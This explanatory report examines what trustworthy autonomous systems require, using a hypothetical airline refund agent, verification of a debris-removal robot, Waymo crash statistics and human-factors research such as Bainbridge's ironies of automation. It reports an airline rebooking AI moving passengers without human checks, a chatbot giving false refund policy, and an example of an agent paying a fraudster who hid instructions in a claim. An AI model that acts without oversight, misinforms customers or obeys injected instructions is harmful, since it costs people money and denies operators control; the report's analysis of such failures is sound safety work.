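# Trustworthy autonomous systems: what the term requires, and whether reliability, recovery and fit with human work matter more than efficiency

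## What autonomy, reliability and trustworthiness mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little or no human direction while it acts. Examples include driverless cars, drones, some robots and a growing amount of ordinary software. People who depend on such a system cannot correct each step as it happens, so they need another reason to rely on it. Engineers, psychologists and public bodies call that reason "trustworthiness", but they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

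An airline might use a software agent to handle refund claims. When a passenger writes in about a cancelled flight, the agent reads the message, finds the booking, looks up the fare rules, works out whether the airline owes money and, if it does, sends the payment. No employee approves the individual claim. This is an AI agent in the current sense of the term because it runs on a language model and uses other software (the booking database, the payment system) over many steps. If the airline also runs an agent that rebooks passengers, and each agent's actions affect the other's results, the two form a multiagent system.

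This refund agent is invented, but airlines already run systems much like it. Gatemand (2026) reported in *Airline's AI rebooks passengers without asking* that American Airlines' rebooking AI was moving passengers off flights they could still make, and that no human was checking its work.

### Automation and autonomy

Suppose the airline had instead written a script that refunds every ticket on a cancelled flight at midnight. The script also needs no supervision, but it is automation because its programmers decided in advance what it does in each case. The refund agent has to interpret a message that nobody anticipated. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by predictability: automated systems generally behave in a fully deterministic way, while autonomous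 ones often rely on perception, learning and self-adaptation. The distinction is not clean, because the paper counts a rule-based autopilot as autonomous, although it contains no AI, and excludes a recommendation engine, which contains AI but takes no action of its own. A better test is whether a person directs the action when it happens, whatever technique the system uses.

Autonomy also comes in degrees. The University of Southampton, in *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020), describes systems that make decisions "with little or no human control" and includes automated software among them. King's College London, in *trusted autonomous systems hub*, allows for "varying levels of human control". An airline can make its AI agent less autonomous without changing the model by requiring a clerk to approve every refund above $500.

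Reliability is consistently correct service over a stated period under stated conditions. "The agent gets 98% of refunds right" describes capability, which is what a system can achieve on a task, usually given as an average success rate. To make it a reliability claim, the airline has to add a period and an operating envelope, which is the range of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim holds (for example, messages in English about tickets bought directly from the airline). Efficiency is output per unit of time, money or computation, such as claims closed per dollar. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) says learned components make reliability claims much harder to support, because traditional systems achieve reliability through provable properties and known limits, whereas a learned system's behaviour emerges from millions of interacting parameters. This difference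 affects both what "reliable" means and what it takes to demonstrate it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of a person who accepts depending on someone or something. Here that person may be the passenger, or the finance manager who lets the agent spend the airline's money. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the agent that justify such dependence, whether or not anyone trusts it.

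*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is the source of much of the engineering vocabulary. It defines trust as "accepted dependence" and adds that the acceptance may be explicit, unthinking or unwilling, as when someone has no alternative. In the paper's account, the less provision one party makes for the other's failures, the more it trusts the other. By that measure, an airline that pays whatever the agent approves trusts the agent more than one that reconciles the payments every evening.

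Devitt uses "trust" more narrowly in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, observing that people already rely on systems they do not trust, such as apps whose unreasonable privacy policies they accept in order to get the service. The disagreement matters in practice. If the airline closes its telephone line and every passenger then uses the refund agent, the usage figures show that passengers depend on the agent, but very little about whether they trust it.

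Trust and trustworthiness can fail to match in two ways. One is that a person trusts a system that does not deserve it, which can happen even when the person has good reasons. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the site gave the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot reasonably, since a customer had no way of knowing that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees.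 The chatbot only gave information and moved no money, so it was simpler than the refund agent.

The opposite mistake is refusing a good system. Máté and colleagues note that a technically trustworthy system may fail to inspire trust if users cannot assess what it can do. Passengers who have read about the Air Canada case might queue for an hour to avoid a refund agent that would have paid them correctly in a minute. A refusal can also cover a whole class of systems, as when United barred AI agents, citing security risks and a possible breach of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (November 2026). Such a ban excludes any sound agents along with the unsound ones, but it does not show that any of them were sound, and an airline may have good reason to turn away even an accurate agent.

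To avoid both mistakes, a user needs calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the system can do. Such trust usually varies by task. Steghöfer, Kiefhaber and colleagues (2010), in *Trustworthy Organic Computing Systems*, give the example of a patient who trusts a doctor with a diagnosis but not with a car repair. Suppose the refund agent handles nearly all cancellation claims correctly but gets a third of bereavement claims wrong. A finance manager with calibrated trust lets the cancellation claims through and sends the bereavement claims to a clerk. To do that, the manager must know both error rates. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, similarly argue that a system must be safe and that people must be able to see that it is.

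### From fault to error to failure

Avižienis and colleagues also gave the field its standard account of how systems go wrong. A failure is an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error. In the refund agent, the chain might run as follows.

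1. In March the airline stops accepting bereavement claims after travel, and nobody updates the agent's copy of the fare rules. The outdated rule is a fault. For weeks no passenger asks about bereavement, so the fault is dormant.
2. In May a passenger asks. The agent applies the old rule and marks the claim "eligible". The fault is now active, and the wrong entry is an error. Until some check detects it, it is a latent error.
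3. The agent tells the passenger that a refund is on its way. The wrong information has now reached the user, and this is the failure.
4. The agent also sends the claim to the payment system, which works perfectly and pays out money that nobody owes. The failure of one system has become a fault for the next.

An error does not always lead to failure. The payment system might have its own copy of the current rules and reject the claim, or the passenger might withdraw the request before anything uses the wrong entry. Recovery means detecting a fault, limiting its effects and returning to correct service or a safe state. Here, a nightly comparison of the agent's decisions with the current policy could detect the fault, a hold on payments would limit the damage, and the airline would then correct the rule and write to the passengers concerned. Availability is the share of time the system delivers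 correct service, so it depends on how quickly the system recovers as well as how often it fails.

Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what the system is for, which the written specification may describe badly. The airline's instructions might tell the agent to reject all claims on its cheapest fares because their author forgot that the airline itself might cancel a flight. If it does, the agent can follow its instructions exactly and still give the passenger the wrong answer. The fault is in the specification, so testing the agent against that specification would not find it. People often recognise such a fault only from its consequences, and Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can for this reason be "subjective and disputable".

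### Three definitions of trustworthiness

Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted", and consider trustworthiness to have essentially the same goals. This report calls the idea justified reliance. They also define a dependable system as one that avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, so the refund agent can make mistakes and still be dependable. The definition leaves open who decides what is acceptable. The airline will worry about refunds it paid wrongly, while passengers will worry about claims it wrongly denied.

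*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) objects that the attributes in the 2004 taxonomy may neglect verifiability and ethics. The objection is too strong on verifiability, since the taxonomy discusses testing, proof and fault forecasting at length as ways to justify confidence. The concern about ethics is fair, because an agent could meet every dependability target while treating one group of passengers worse than another if nobody had written fairness into its specification.

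The Trustworthy Software Foundation's *TS Framework*, a British scheme for software in general, replaces the single formula with five facets. The failures in the right-hand column are examples from the refund agent.

| Facet | What the software must do | A refund agent that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Operate without causing harm | Cancels a stranded passenger's onward ticket while processing a claim |
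| Reliability | Operate correctly | Approves one claim and denies an identical one |
| Availability | Operate when required | Goes offline during the storm that grounds the fleet |
| Resilience | Recover from errors quickly and completely | Gets the corrected fare rule but leaves its earlier wrong decisions standing |
| Security | Withstand malware, hackers and accidental misuse | Pays a fraudster who has hidden instructions in a claim |

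A system is easier to test against a list like this than against the word "justified". The list also gives recovery its own heading, whereas the 2004 taxonomy treats it as a means of attaining dependability. *Trustworthiness*, by the Advisory Committee on Trustworthy Systems, keeps the same five facets and places recovery and robustness under resilience. The Foundation bases the level of trustworthiness that software needs on the software's purpose and the worst effect a defect could have, so a refund agent need not meet the same standard as a flight controller.

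The five facets leave out the people around the system. They don't require that a passenger can understand a refusal or that a clerk can step in. In work on large self-organising systems, Steghöfer and colleagues had already added credibility and usability to a similar list, so that users can follow what the system does and intervene when they disagree. These additions come close to human integration, the fit between what a system does and the tasks, roles, knowledge and responsibilities of the people around it.

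The UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems research programme seeks systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice", as the University of Southampton puts it. Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* pairs objective assurance and certification with the more subjective view of users, industry and the public. The other two definitions don't require that people trust the system in practice. This matters because a refund agent that passes every audit achieves little if no passenger will use it. But the phrase sets no threshold for "in principle", and it makes trust a goal in itself. An airline could raise trust by giving its agent a friendlier tone without reducing the error rate. The phrase lacks the requirement that trust be calibrated, which is the only one that would rule this out.

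Trustworthiness has no generally agreed definition. Máté and colleagues gathered 128 works and found schemes that list anywhere from five characteristics to more than 40. They quote an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723, which defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. NIST, the US standards agency, lists several definitions, including one in which trustworthiness is an attribute of "a person or enterprise". Some of the disagreement arises because separate research communities use the word differently. Flammini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, observe that specialists in "trustworthy AI" gave it a distinct meaning that includes ethical dilemmas and legal accountability.

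### Reliability, recovery and human integration against efficiency

If trustworthiness has many parts, users may care about some more than others. One thesis is that they value reliability, recovery and fit with human work above efficiency. This thesis contains three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

- **Users rank reliability above efficiency.** Passengers would accept a slower or dearer refund agent that decides correctly more often.
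- **Users rank recovery above efficiency.** They would give up some speed for an agent that detects its mistakes and puts them right.
- **Users rank human integration above efficiency.** Refund clerks would close fewer claims a day in exchange for an agent whose cases they can follow, take over and answer for.

The claim that reliability, recovery and fit with human work matter more than efficiency is better treated as a combination of concerns than as one author's doctrine. Abeywickrama and colleagues come close to it when they criticise developers for often specifying machine-learning applications by optimisation and efficiency measures instead of by what stakeholders need, but they do not rank users' priorities. Máté and colleagues describe users of a robot vacuum cleaner who want it to clean reliably, return to its dock and recover when stuck, but they wrote the example to illustrate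 a method and did not survey owners. Avižienis and colleagues conclude that a user usually needs "an appropriate balance" of properties, and that in some settings the focus is on average response time, which counts against any fixed order.

Efficiency is also harder to separate from the other properties than the thesis suggests. Chance and colleagues describe one scheme that counts efficiency as part of trustworthiness, under agility. In the 2004 taxonomy, late service is a timing failure. A correct refund that takes six months is therefore unreliable as well as slow, and a passenger's complaint about it could be counted under either reliability or efficiency. A fair test of the three claims has to offer people a choice between two usable versions of the system, where one has more of one property but less of another.

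What users prefer can differ from what designers ought to pursue. In the vacuum cleaner example from Máté and colleagues, users largely do not consider electrical safety, while certification agencies insist on it, so a designer who followed only users' preferences would leave it out. What designers do in practice does not settle what users prefer or what designers ought to pursue. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a study of multiagent systems built on large language models, found that designers considered performance efficiency in 48.1% of cases and reliability in 37.7%. The gap may reflect users' wishes, or it may arise because running time and computing cost are easy to measure.

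There are four main positions on what should come first. The first holds that trustworthiness is dependability backed by evidence. In a similar vein, Sifakis and Harel argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023) that end-to-end machine learning fails to provide it. The second holds that a system earns reliance by fitting into the work of the people around it, however well it performs alone. The third puts capability and efficiency first, because a system has to be worth using before its other qualities matter. The fourth reserves trust for people and institutions, so a passenger may rely on the refund agent but can trust only the airline that runs it.

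## The view that trustworthiness is dependability backed by evidence

Engineers who build aircraft and railways, and computer scientists who prove properties of software, tend to think a system deserves reliance when evidence shows that its failures are rare and the worst do limited damage. The airline could test its refund agent for months to show that wrong payments are rare. It could also program the payment system to refuse any refund above $500 unless a clerk has approved it. It would then know the most a single wrong payment could cost, even if it knew nothing about the language model making the decisions.

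This view starts from the fact that users can see little of how a system works. A passenger boarding an aircraft cannot inspect the flight software, and a smooth flight last week provides almost no evidence about a fault that appears once in a hundred million hours. A familiar brand or a pleasant interface is no better evidence, since a bad system can have both. To justify relying on the software, the passenger needs evidence that someone other than the manufacturer can check. Aviation has relied on such evidence for decades, and Sifakis and Harel put the level of confidence it reaches at around one failure per billion hours of flight.

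### Why Sifakis and Harel propose a hybrid

Sifakis and Harel doubt that autonomous systems can reach that level by either of the usual routes. In model-based design, engineers write down what the system must do, divide those requirements among its components, then check the components and the whole system against them. This works if the engineers know the requirements at the start and can list what might go wrong. They can do that for a lift, but one analysis that Sifakis and Harel cite identified 176 types of hazard for a driverless car, and the traditional method needs a way to detect and contain each one. Components that are individually correct can also combine badly. If four driverless cars reach a four-way stop together and each strictly obeys the right-of-way rule, all four may wait forever. The two researchers conclude that formally verifying the properties of a whole autonomous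 system is not feasible.

The other route is end-to-end machine learning, in which developers train a system to turn sensor readings directly into driving commands. Developers don't have to list the hazards, but nobody can explain why the car steers as it does, so engineers have no design to check against the requirements. Sifakis and Harel mention an autopilot that reportedly mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A human driver would not do this, knowing that traffic lights do not hang in the sky.

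Sifakis and Harel's hybrid gives perception to neural networks and leaves decisions to software that engineers can model. One level of the decision software avoids collisions from moment to moment, another handles manoeuvres such as overtaking, and a third plans the route. Engineers can then prove, for example, that the collision-avoidance module keeps a safe distance from every obstacle reported to it. They call this "relative verification", because the proof assumes that the learned parts are correct. That is a large assumption, because if the perception software misses a cyclist, the car can hit the cyclist even if the module behaves exactly as proved. Sifakis and Harel accept that "correct" perception would presumably be a matter of probability, which means that the guarantee for the whole car is no better than the statistics for its perception.

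Sifakis and Harel would therefore add protection while the system runs. In a runtime assurance architecture, a trusted monitor checks the output of an untrusted system, such as a neural network, against a few essential safety properties. When it detects a violation, it hands control to a simpler trusted system that provides a minimal service, and it can hand control back later. In a car, the simpler system might brake and pull over. The monitor has to detect the danger while braking can still help, which requires a good model of how the car moves. A cautious monitor will also interrupt some manoeuvres that would have ended well. Sifakis and Harel acknowledge this kind of drawback when they describe hybrid design as a search for tradeoffs between trustworthiness and performance. They doubt that even these methods will match the level of confidence achieved in aviation, and they recommend being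 less ambitious about full autonomy.

They treat learned components as impossible to verify formally, although they mention promising early work on neural networks. That work has since grown. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of an international workshop, describes tools that prove properties of trained networks, and "shields" that keep a learning system from taking actions that would break a safety rule. The tools still scale poorly and can express only a limited range of properties. Even "avoid collisions with pedestrians" is hard to state in a form that a prover can use.

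### Certification in three layers

Certification is an independent body's finding that a system complies with the relevant regulations. Most existing standards contain little about autonomy because they were written on the assumption that a trained person would make the judgements. In *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) propose dividing an autonomous system by the kind of decision it makes, because different decisions need different evidence.

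Their lowest layer, Reactions, responds directly to the environment, as an autopilot does when it holds an aircraft on course. Engineers have long tested such systems and have also used theorem proving to show that control systems are stable. Regulators could help by standardising how systems in a given field sense and act on their surroundings.

The Rules layer applies explicit rules to a description of the situation. The refund agent's fare rules belong here, and the rules of the air would too if regulators published them in a logical form that software could process. Proof tools such as model checkers suit this layer well. A model checker explores every state that a model of the system can reach and, if one breaks a rule, produces the steps that led there. At the time, Fisher and colleagues knew of no industrial-strength system that worked at this layer.

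The top layer, Principles, deals with situations that the rules do not cover, or in which obeying them would do harm. Suppose a drone is about to crash, and the only empty ground lies inside a zone it may not enter. It should warn air traffic control and enter the zone, because it would otherwise come down on a populated area. Regulators cannot write a rule for every such case, but they can set priorities, such as putting human life before the aircraft. Researchers have applied model checking to programs that represent goals and beliefs explicitly, which lets the researchers verify why a program chose an action as well as what it did. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing this layer.

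The framework is harder to apply to an AI agent, because a language model does not keep its rules and principles in separate components that an inspector can read. The airline could partly apply it by putting the fare rules into a separate conventional program that checks each refund before payment. An inspector could certify that program, but not the model's judgement.

Fisher and colleagues suggest working out what a system must do by starting with the licence a human needs for the same job and asking what the examiners take for granted. For example, examiners don't test whether a pilot would notice that a wing had come off, but software needs an explicit requirement to treat this as a fault. A written exam would also prove little about a program that can memorise the answers.

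They also want regulators to specify how much service the system must provide. An automated air traffic controller could keep aircraft from ever coming too close by grounding all of them. A safety requirement therefore needs to be paired with a minimum level of service, so even engineers who put dependability first have to include some efficiency requirement in the specification.

### Proofs, monitors and assurance cases for a debris-removal robot

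One of the 11 case studies in the 2026 workshop report is a robotic arm that would grasp a spent rocket motor by its nozzle in orbit and pull it in. Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, describe how they verified the system when its software was almost complete. They began with a model of the system's components, and *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reports that this prompted some reorganisation of the system. They then wrote 20 requirements. Two cover the whole mission. The first is that the spacecraft shall grasp the target at the best point and draw it closer, and the second is that it shall not collide with the target. The other 18 set out what these two require of the camera, the software, the arm and the gripper. The team entered all 20 in FRET, a NASA tool that translates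 restricted English into temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or after some event.

Static verification examines software without running it. The team rewrote the grasp-selection algorithm in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. A Dafny programmer states what must be true before a piece of code runs and what will be true afterwards, and the prover checks that the second holds whenever the first does. The team proved, among other things, that the chosen grasp is one of the candidates and has the best score among them. The proof holds for every input that meets the stated conditions, which no number of test images could show. But the proof applies to the Dafny version, while the robot runs Python. The Dafny version replaces some Python library functions with simplified ones and uses exact real numbers where a computer would round.

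Runtime verification checks an actual run of the system against a formal requirement. The team generated monitors for eight of the requirements. One waits until the gripper closes, then checks that it is near the chosen point. A monitor covers only the runs that take place, but it works on the real machine, with its friction and imperfect sensors. To test the monitors, the team cut the grip force from 180 newtons to 40. The target slipped out of the gripper, and two monitors reported violations. The team injected only this one fault, and the monitors read log files after the run, so the experiment shows that they can diagnose a failure, not that they can prevent one.

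The monitors also showed that the robot met its requirements for grip force and pulling distance in simulation but violated both on the physical testbed. The arm's safety mode stopped it before it had pulled the target the required 0.3 metres, and the gripper could not always reach its maximum force of 180 newtons. The team reduced the required pull to at least 0.2 metres and, based on experiments, set the required force at 100 to 180 newtons. This was probably the right correction, but an outside assessor would still want to see the history of the changes, because correcting a mistaken requirement can look the same in the documents as loosening a sound one until the hardware passes.

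An assurance case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Part of the case for the debris robot might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What the argument still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The software picks the best grasp it has found | Dafny proof | The Python code behaves like the Dafny version |
| The gripper closes only near the chosen point | Monitor, on simulated and physical runs | Conditions in orbit resemble those runs |
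| The grip is strong enough to hold the target | Monitor, experiments and one injected fault | 100 newtons will hold a real motor in orbit |
| The target is motionless before contact | None, because the team kept it still | The spacecraft can match the motion of real debris |

The last row is the most worrying, since an abandoned rocket motor may well be tumbling. The team acknowledged that a deployed system would need some way to tell whether the target was moving. Laying out the argument this way makes the gap easy to find, which is much of the value of an assurance case, but it doesn't produce an overall level of confidence. In their workshop report, Farrell and colleagues leave open how to combine proofs, monitors and tests in one defensible argument, and whether different techniques applied to the same system check the same property.

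### How much testing is enough

Testing can put a number on reliability, but the number of trials it takes is often a surprise. Suppose the refund agent gets each claim wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

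Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. To show that the agent gets fewer than 1 in 10,000 claims wrong, the airline needs about 30,000 claims without an error. If it finds one error, the 3 becomes 4.7 and it needs about 47,000 claims.

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand claims from a single storm would mostly repeat the same question. The system must also stay the same, so if the airline switches to a new language model, it can't simply carry over the old count. By the same formula, showing a rate of one failure per billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. No manufacturer can test for that long, which is a strong argument for models and proofs.

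Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The US death rate from road crashes was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about twelve and a half years.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

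| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars have driven more than enough miles to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers. Human drivers would have had roughly 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about 180, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. For serious injuries and deaths together, the figures imply about three crashes against an expected 58. The reduction varies by crash type, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes.

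At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, however, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with none would barely show that Waymo does better on deaths alone. A single death would raise the required mileage from 275 million to about 435 million. The national rate is only a rough benchmark because it includes motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

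Research from outside Waymo also supports the injury result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its paper *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the sort that people usually report to the police. The second figure involves some judgement, because companies must report scrapes that most drivers would not, and the researchers had to decide which ones to count. They could not calculate a rate for any other company, since only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS also warns that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

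Waymo's record applies to a particular set of operating conditions. The cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) noted, and the cities in the comparison get little or no snow. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. The crash count omits cars that block a junction without hitting anything. Waymo also changes its software, so the miles driven by earlier versions are only indirect evidence about the next one.

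For these reasons, Waymo uses a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, to argue before each release that its cars are safe enough. It then uses the crash record to check whether its process worked, not as proof of that claim. Sifakis and Harel named Waymo among the developers of end-to-end systems for which no rigorous validation exists. The crash record weakens their argument because it provides strong statistical evidence of low injury risk for a system that nobody has proved correct. But most of that evidence became available only after the cars had driven many millions of miles among the public.

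### What a proof leaves out

Proof, by contrast, can come before deployment, but it has usually taken too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Language models can now write machine-checkable proofs, which reduces that work. If it falls far enough, the airline might reasonably ask for a proof that its payment program never pays the same claim twice. Such a proof would cover conventional code but not the language model that decides who gets a refund.

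Critics object that a proof covers only what somebody specified, and the debris robot shows how easily a specification can go wrong even when the proofs are correct. One requirement, written in English, is that the software shall generate "several candidate grasping points". The formal version requires only that the number of candidates be at least zero, which is true of any program, including one that finds none. Another requirement is that the image data must never be empty. To prove that the step which removes distant background points meets this requirement, the team made the Dafny version return the original image whenever the step would have removed everything. This satisfies the requirement, but the next step then receives all the points that should have been removed.

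Fisher and colleagues concede the point. They call model checking "garbage-in, garbage-out" and say that writing models and specifications is its biggest bottleneck. The problem becomes more serious as proofs become easier to produce, because it is then easier to prove the wrong thing. But the objection also applies to testing, since testers look only for the failures they have thought of, and a formal specification is short and explicit enough for an outsider to find the "at least zero". Monitors can help with the assumptions behind a proof. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) used Dafny to verify how a simulated Mars rover interacts with its environment, then used a monitor to check whether the proof's assumptions held while the rover ran.

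These remedies work best when a requirement can be stated as a quantity or an order of events. The workshop report gives "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate" as an example of a property that is difficult even to define. The airline would have the same difficulty defining a requirement that passengers understand why the agent refused their claims, or that a clerk who takes over a case can tell what the agent has already done.

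## The view that trustworthiness depends on fitting into human work

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, start with the clerk who has to take over the case. They argue that a refund agent can pass every test when tested alone and still make the airline worse at paying refunds, because it changes the work of the people around it.

Suppose the airline receives 900 routine claims and 100 hard ones. When clerks handle all of them, they get 2% of the routine claims and 5% of the hard ones wrong, for a total of 23 mistakes. The airline then gives the routine claims to an agent that gets only 1% of them wrong. A test of the agent alone would show that it halved the error rate on routine claims. But the clerks, who used to apply the fare rules all day, now see only the occasional hard claim, and their error rate on those rises to 20%, which brings the total to 29 mistakes.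 These figures are invented, but they show why human factors researchers judge people and machine together.

A system's good record can also be misleading. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) observe in *How to make automated systems team players* that many combinations of people and machines perform adequately only because the people adapt to "uncommunicative and uncooperative machine agents". If a clerk quietly corrects the refund agent's letters before they go out, the airline may credit the agent with the clerk's work.

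### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic version of the argument is in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about industrial process plants. The paper defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

1. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. But designers also make mistakes, and these can be a major source of operating problems.
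2. The operators keep whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Usually they have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.
3. People are bad at monitoring. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.
4. The operators often cannot tell whether the computer is right. The company installed it because it decides faster and takes more into account than they can, so they can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.
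5. Skills fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one.
6. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for what the process is doing. People who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to acquire it.

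Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. The lack of skill can take years to appear. The people who monitored the early automated plants had once run them manually and still had those skills, but later generations of operators would never acquire them. The airline's clerks know the fare rules today because they spent years applying them. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentator's blog post, makes the same comparison with office work where AI agents do the job and a person is supposed to intervene if anything goes wrong.

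In the studies that Bainbridge reviews, automation sometimes made the joint work worse and sometimes improved it. In one, a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operators kept making the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. In another, people controlled a single process better by hand, but an autopilot improved results in a complex cockpit simulator. Assistance seems most useful when people are busy.

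Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a system fails and how difficult or expensive it is to stop. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Pilots cannot shut down an aircraft in flight, so they need regular practice, either in a simulator or by flying manually. Failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the plant, a conclusion that an engineer who puts dependability first would share.

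Bainbridge also argues directly for putting fit with human work above efficiency. If operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. This applies only where somebody has to check the details, so it gives the airline no reason to slow down an agent whose decisions nobody reviews.

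Written procedures can't cover every situation, so designers expect operators to handle the rest. Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies this criticism to the field of human factors itself, which tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability. The paper argues that training, procedures and automation would seldom work without that variation.

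### What joint activity requires

If people have to stay involved, designers need to know what those people require from the machine. One answer comes from the theory of joint activity, which began with the study of how people coordinate when their actions depend on each other. They must agree, often without saying so, to work together and to give notice if they drop out. They must be able to predict and redirect each other. They also need common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions the work depends on, and must repair it when their understanding diverges.

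These requirements are hard for software to meet. An agent that works with people should signal when it cannot do its part, show what it is doing and intends to do, and recognise when a person is struggling. It should accept direction, let people renegotiate the goal or the plan, and draw their attention to what matters without sending too many messages. If a clerk takes over a bereavement claim halfway through, they need to know what the agent has already promised the passenger.

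*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turns this theory into a design method. It distinguishes dependencies the work requires, such as a robot needing someone to open a door, from optional help, such as a warning that it has started to rain. Designers list who could perform each task and who could assist, then work out what the parties need from each other. These needs fall into three categories.

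| Need | Meaning | Example from a robot competition | Example for a refund clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge | A 3D model shows where the robot estimates objects to be | The case file shows what the agent has decided and promised |
| Predictability | Each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan its own | A virtual arm turns red if the real arm cannot reach a position | The agent always stops before a payment above $500 |
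| Directability | Each can influence what the other does | The operator drags a virtual hose to correct the robot's estimate | The clerk corrects one fact and lets the agent continue |

Designers should aim for a sufficient amount of each, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Twenty-six teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a car and attach a hose to a tap. For the hose, Johnson's team first recorded a successful grasp and replayed it as a script. The script often failed because the robot couldn't check its own grasp and the operator no longer had a chance to check it. The team then let the operator preview each step, but the operator still had to abandon the script after any failure. In the final version the operator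 could also change, repeat or skip a step.

In the contest's five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts. Half ran without intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, and the team recovered from all eight. It won with 52 points out of 60, while the runner-up scored 39 and the team that did best on speed came fourth. The winning team's robot still fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's.

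The win is weak evidence for the method, because the teams differed in many other ways and Johnson and colleagues were assessing their own entry. The history of the script is more convincing, since it compares successive versions of one system. Some of the team's choices may have dated. The team left the operator to recognise the hose because it believed software would never do so as reliably. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, so a team today might well give that task to the robot.

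### Why a teammate must report failure

Software agents that work together also have to coordinate. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, in which drivers coordinate by following signs and rules but do not form a team. The theory of joint intentions in *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) explains what else a convoy needs.

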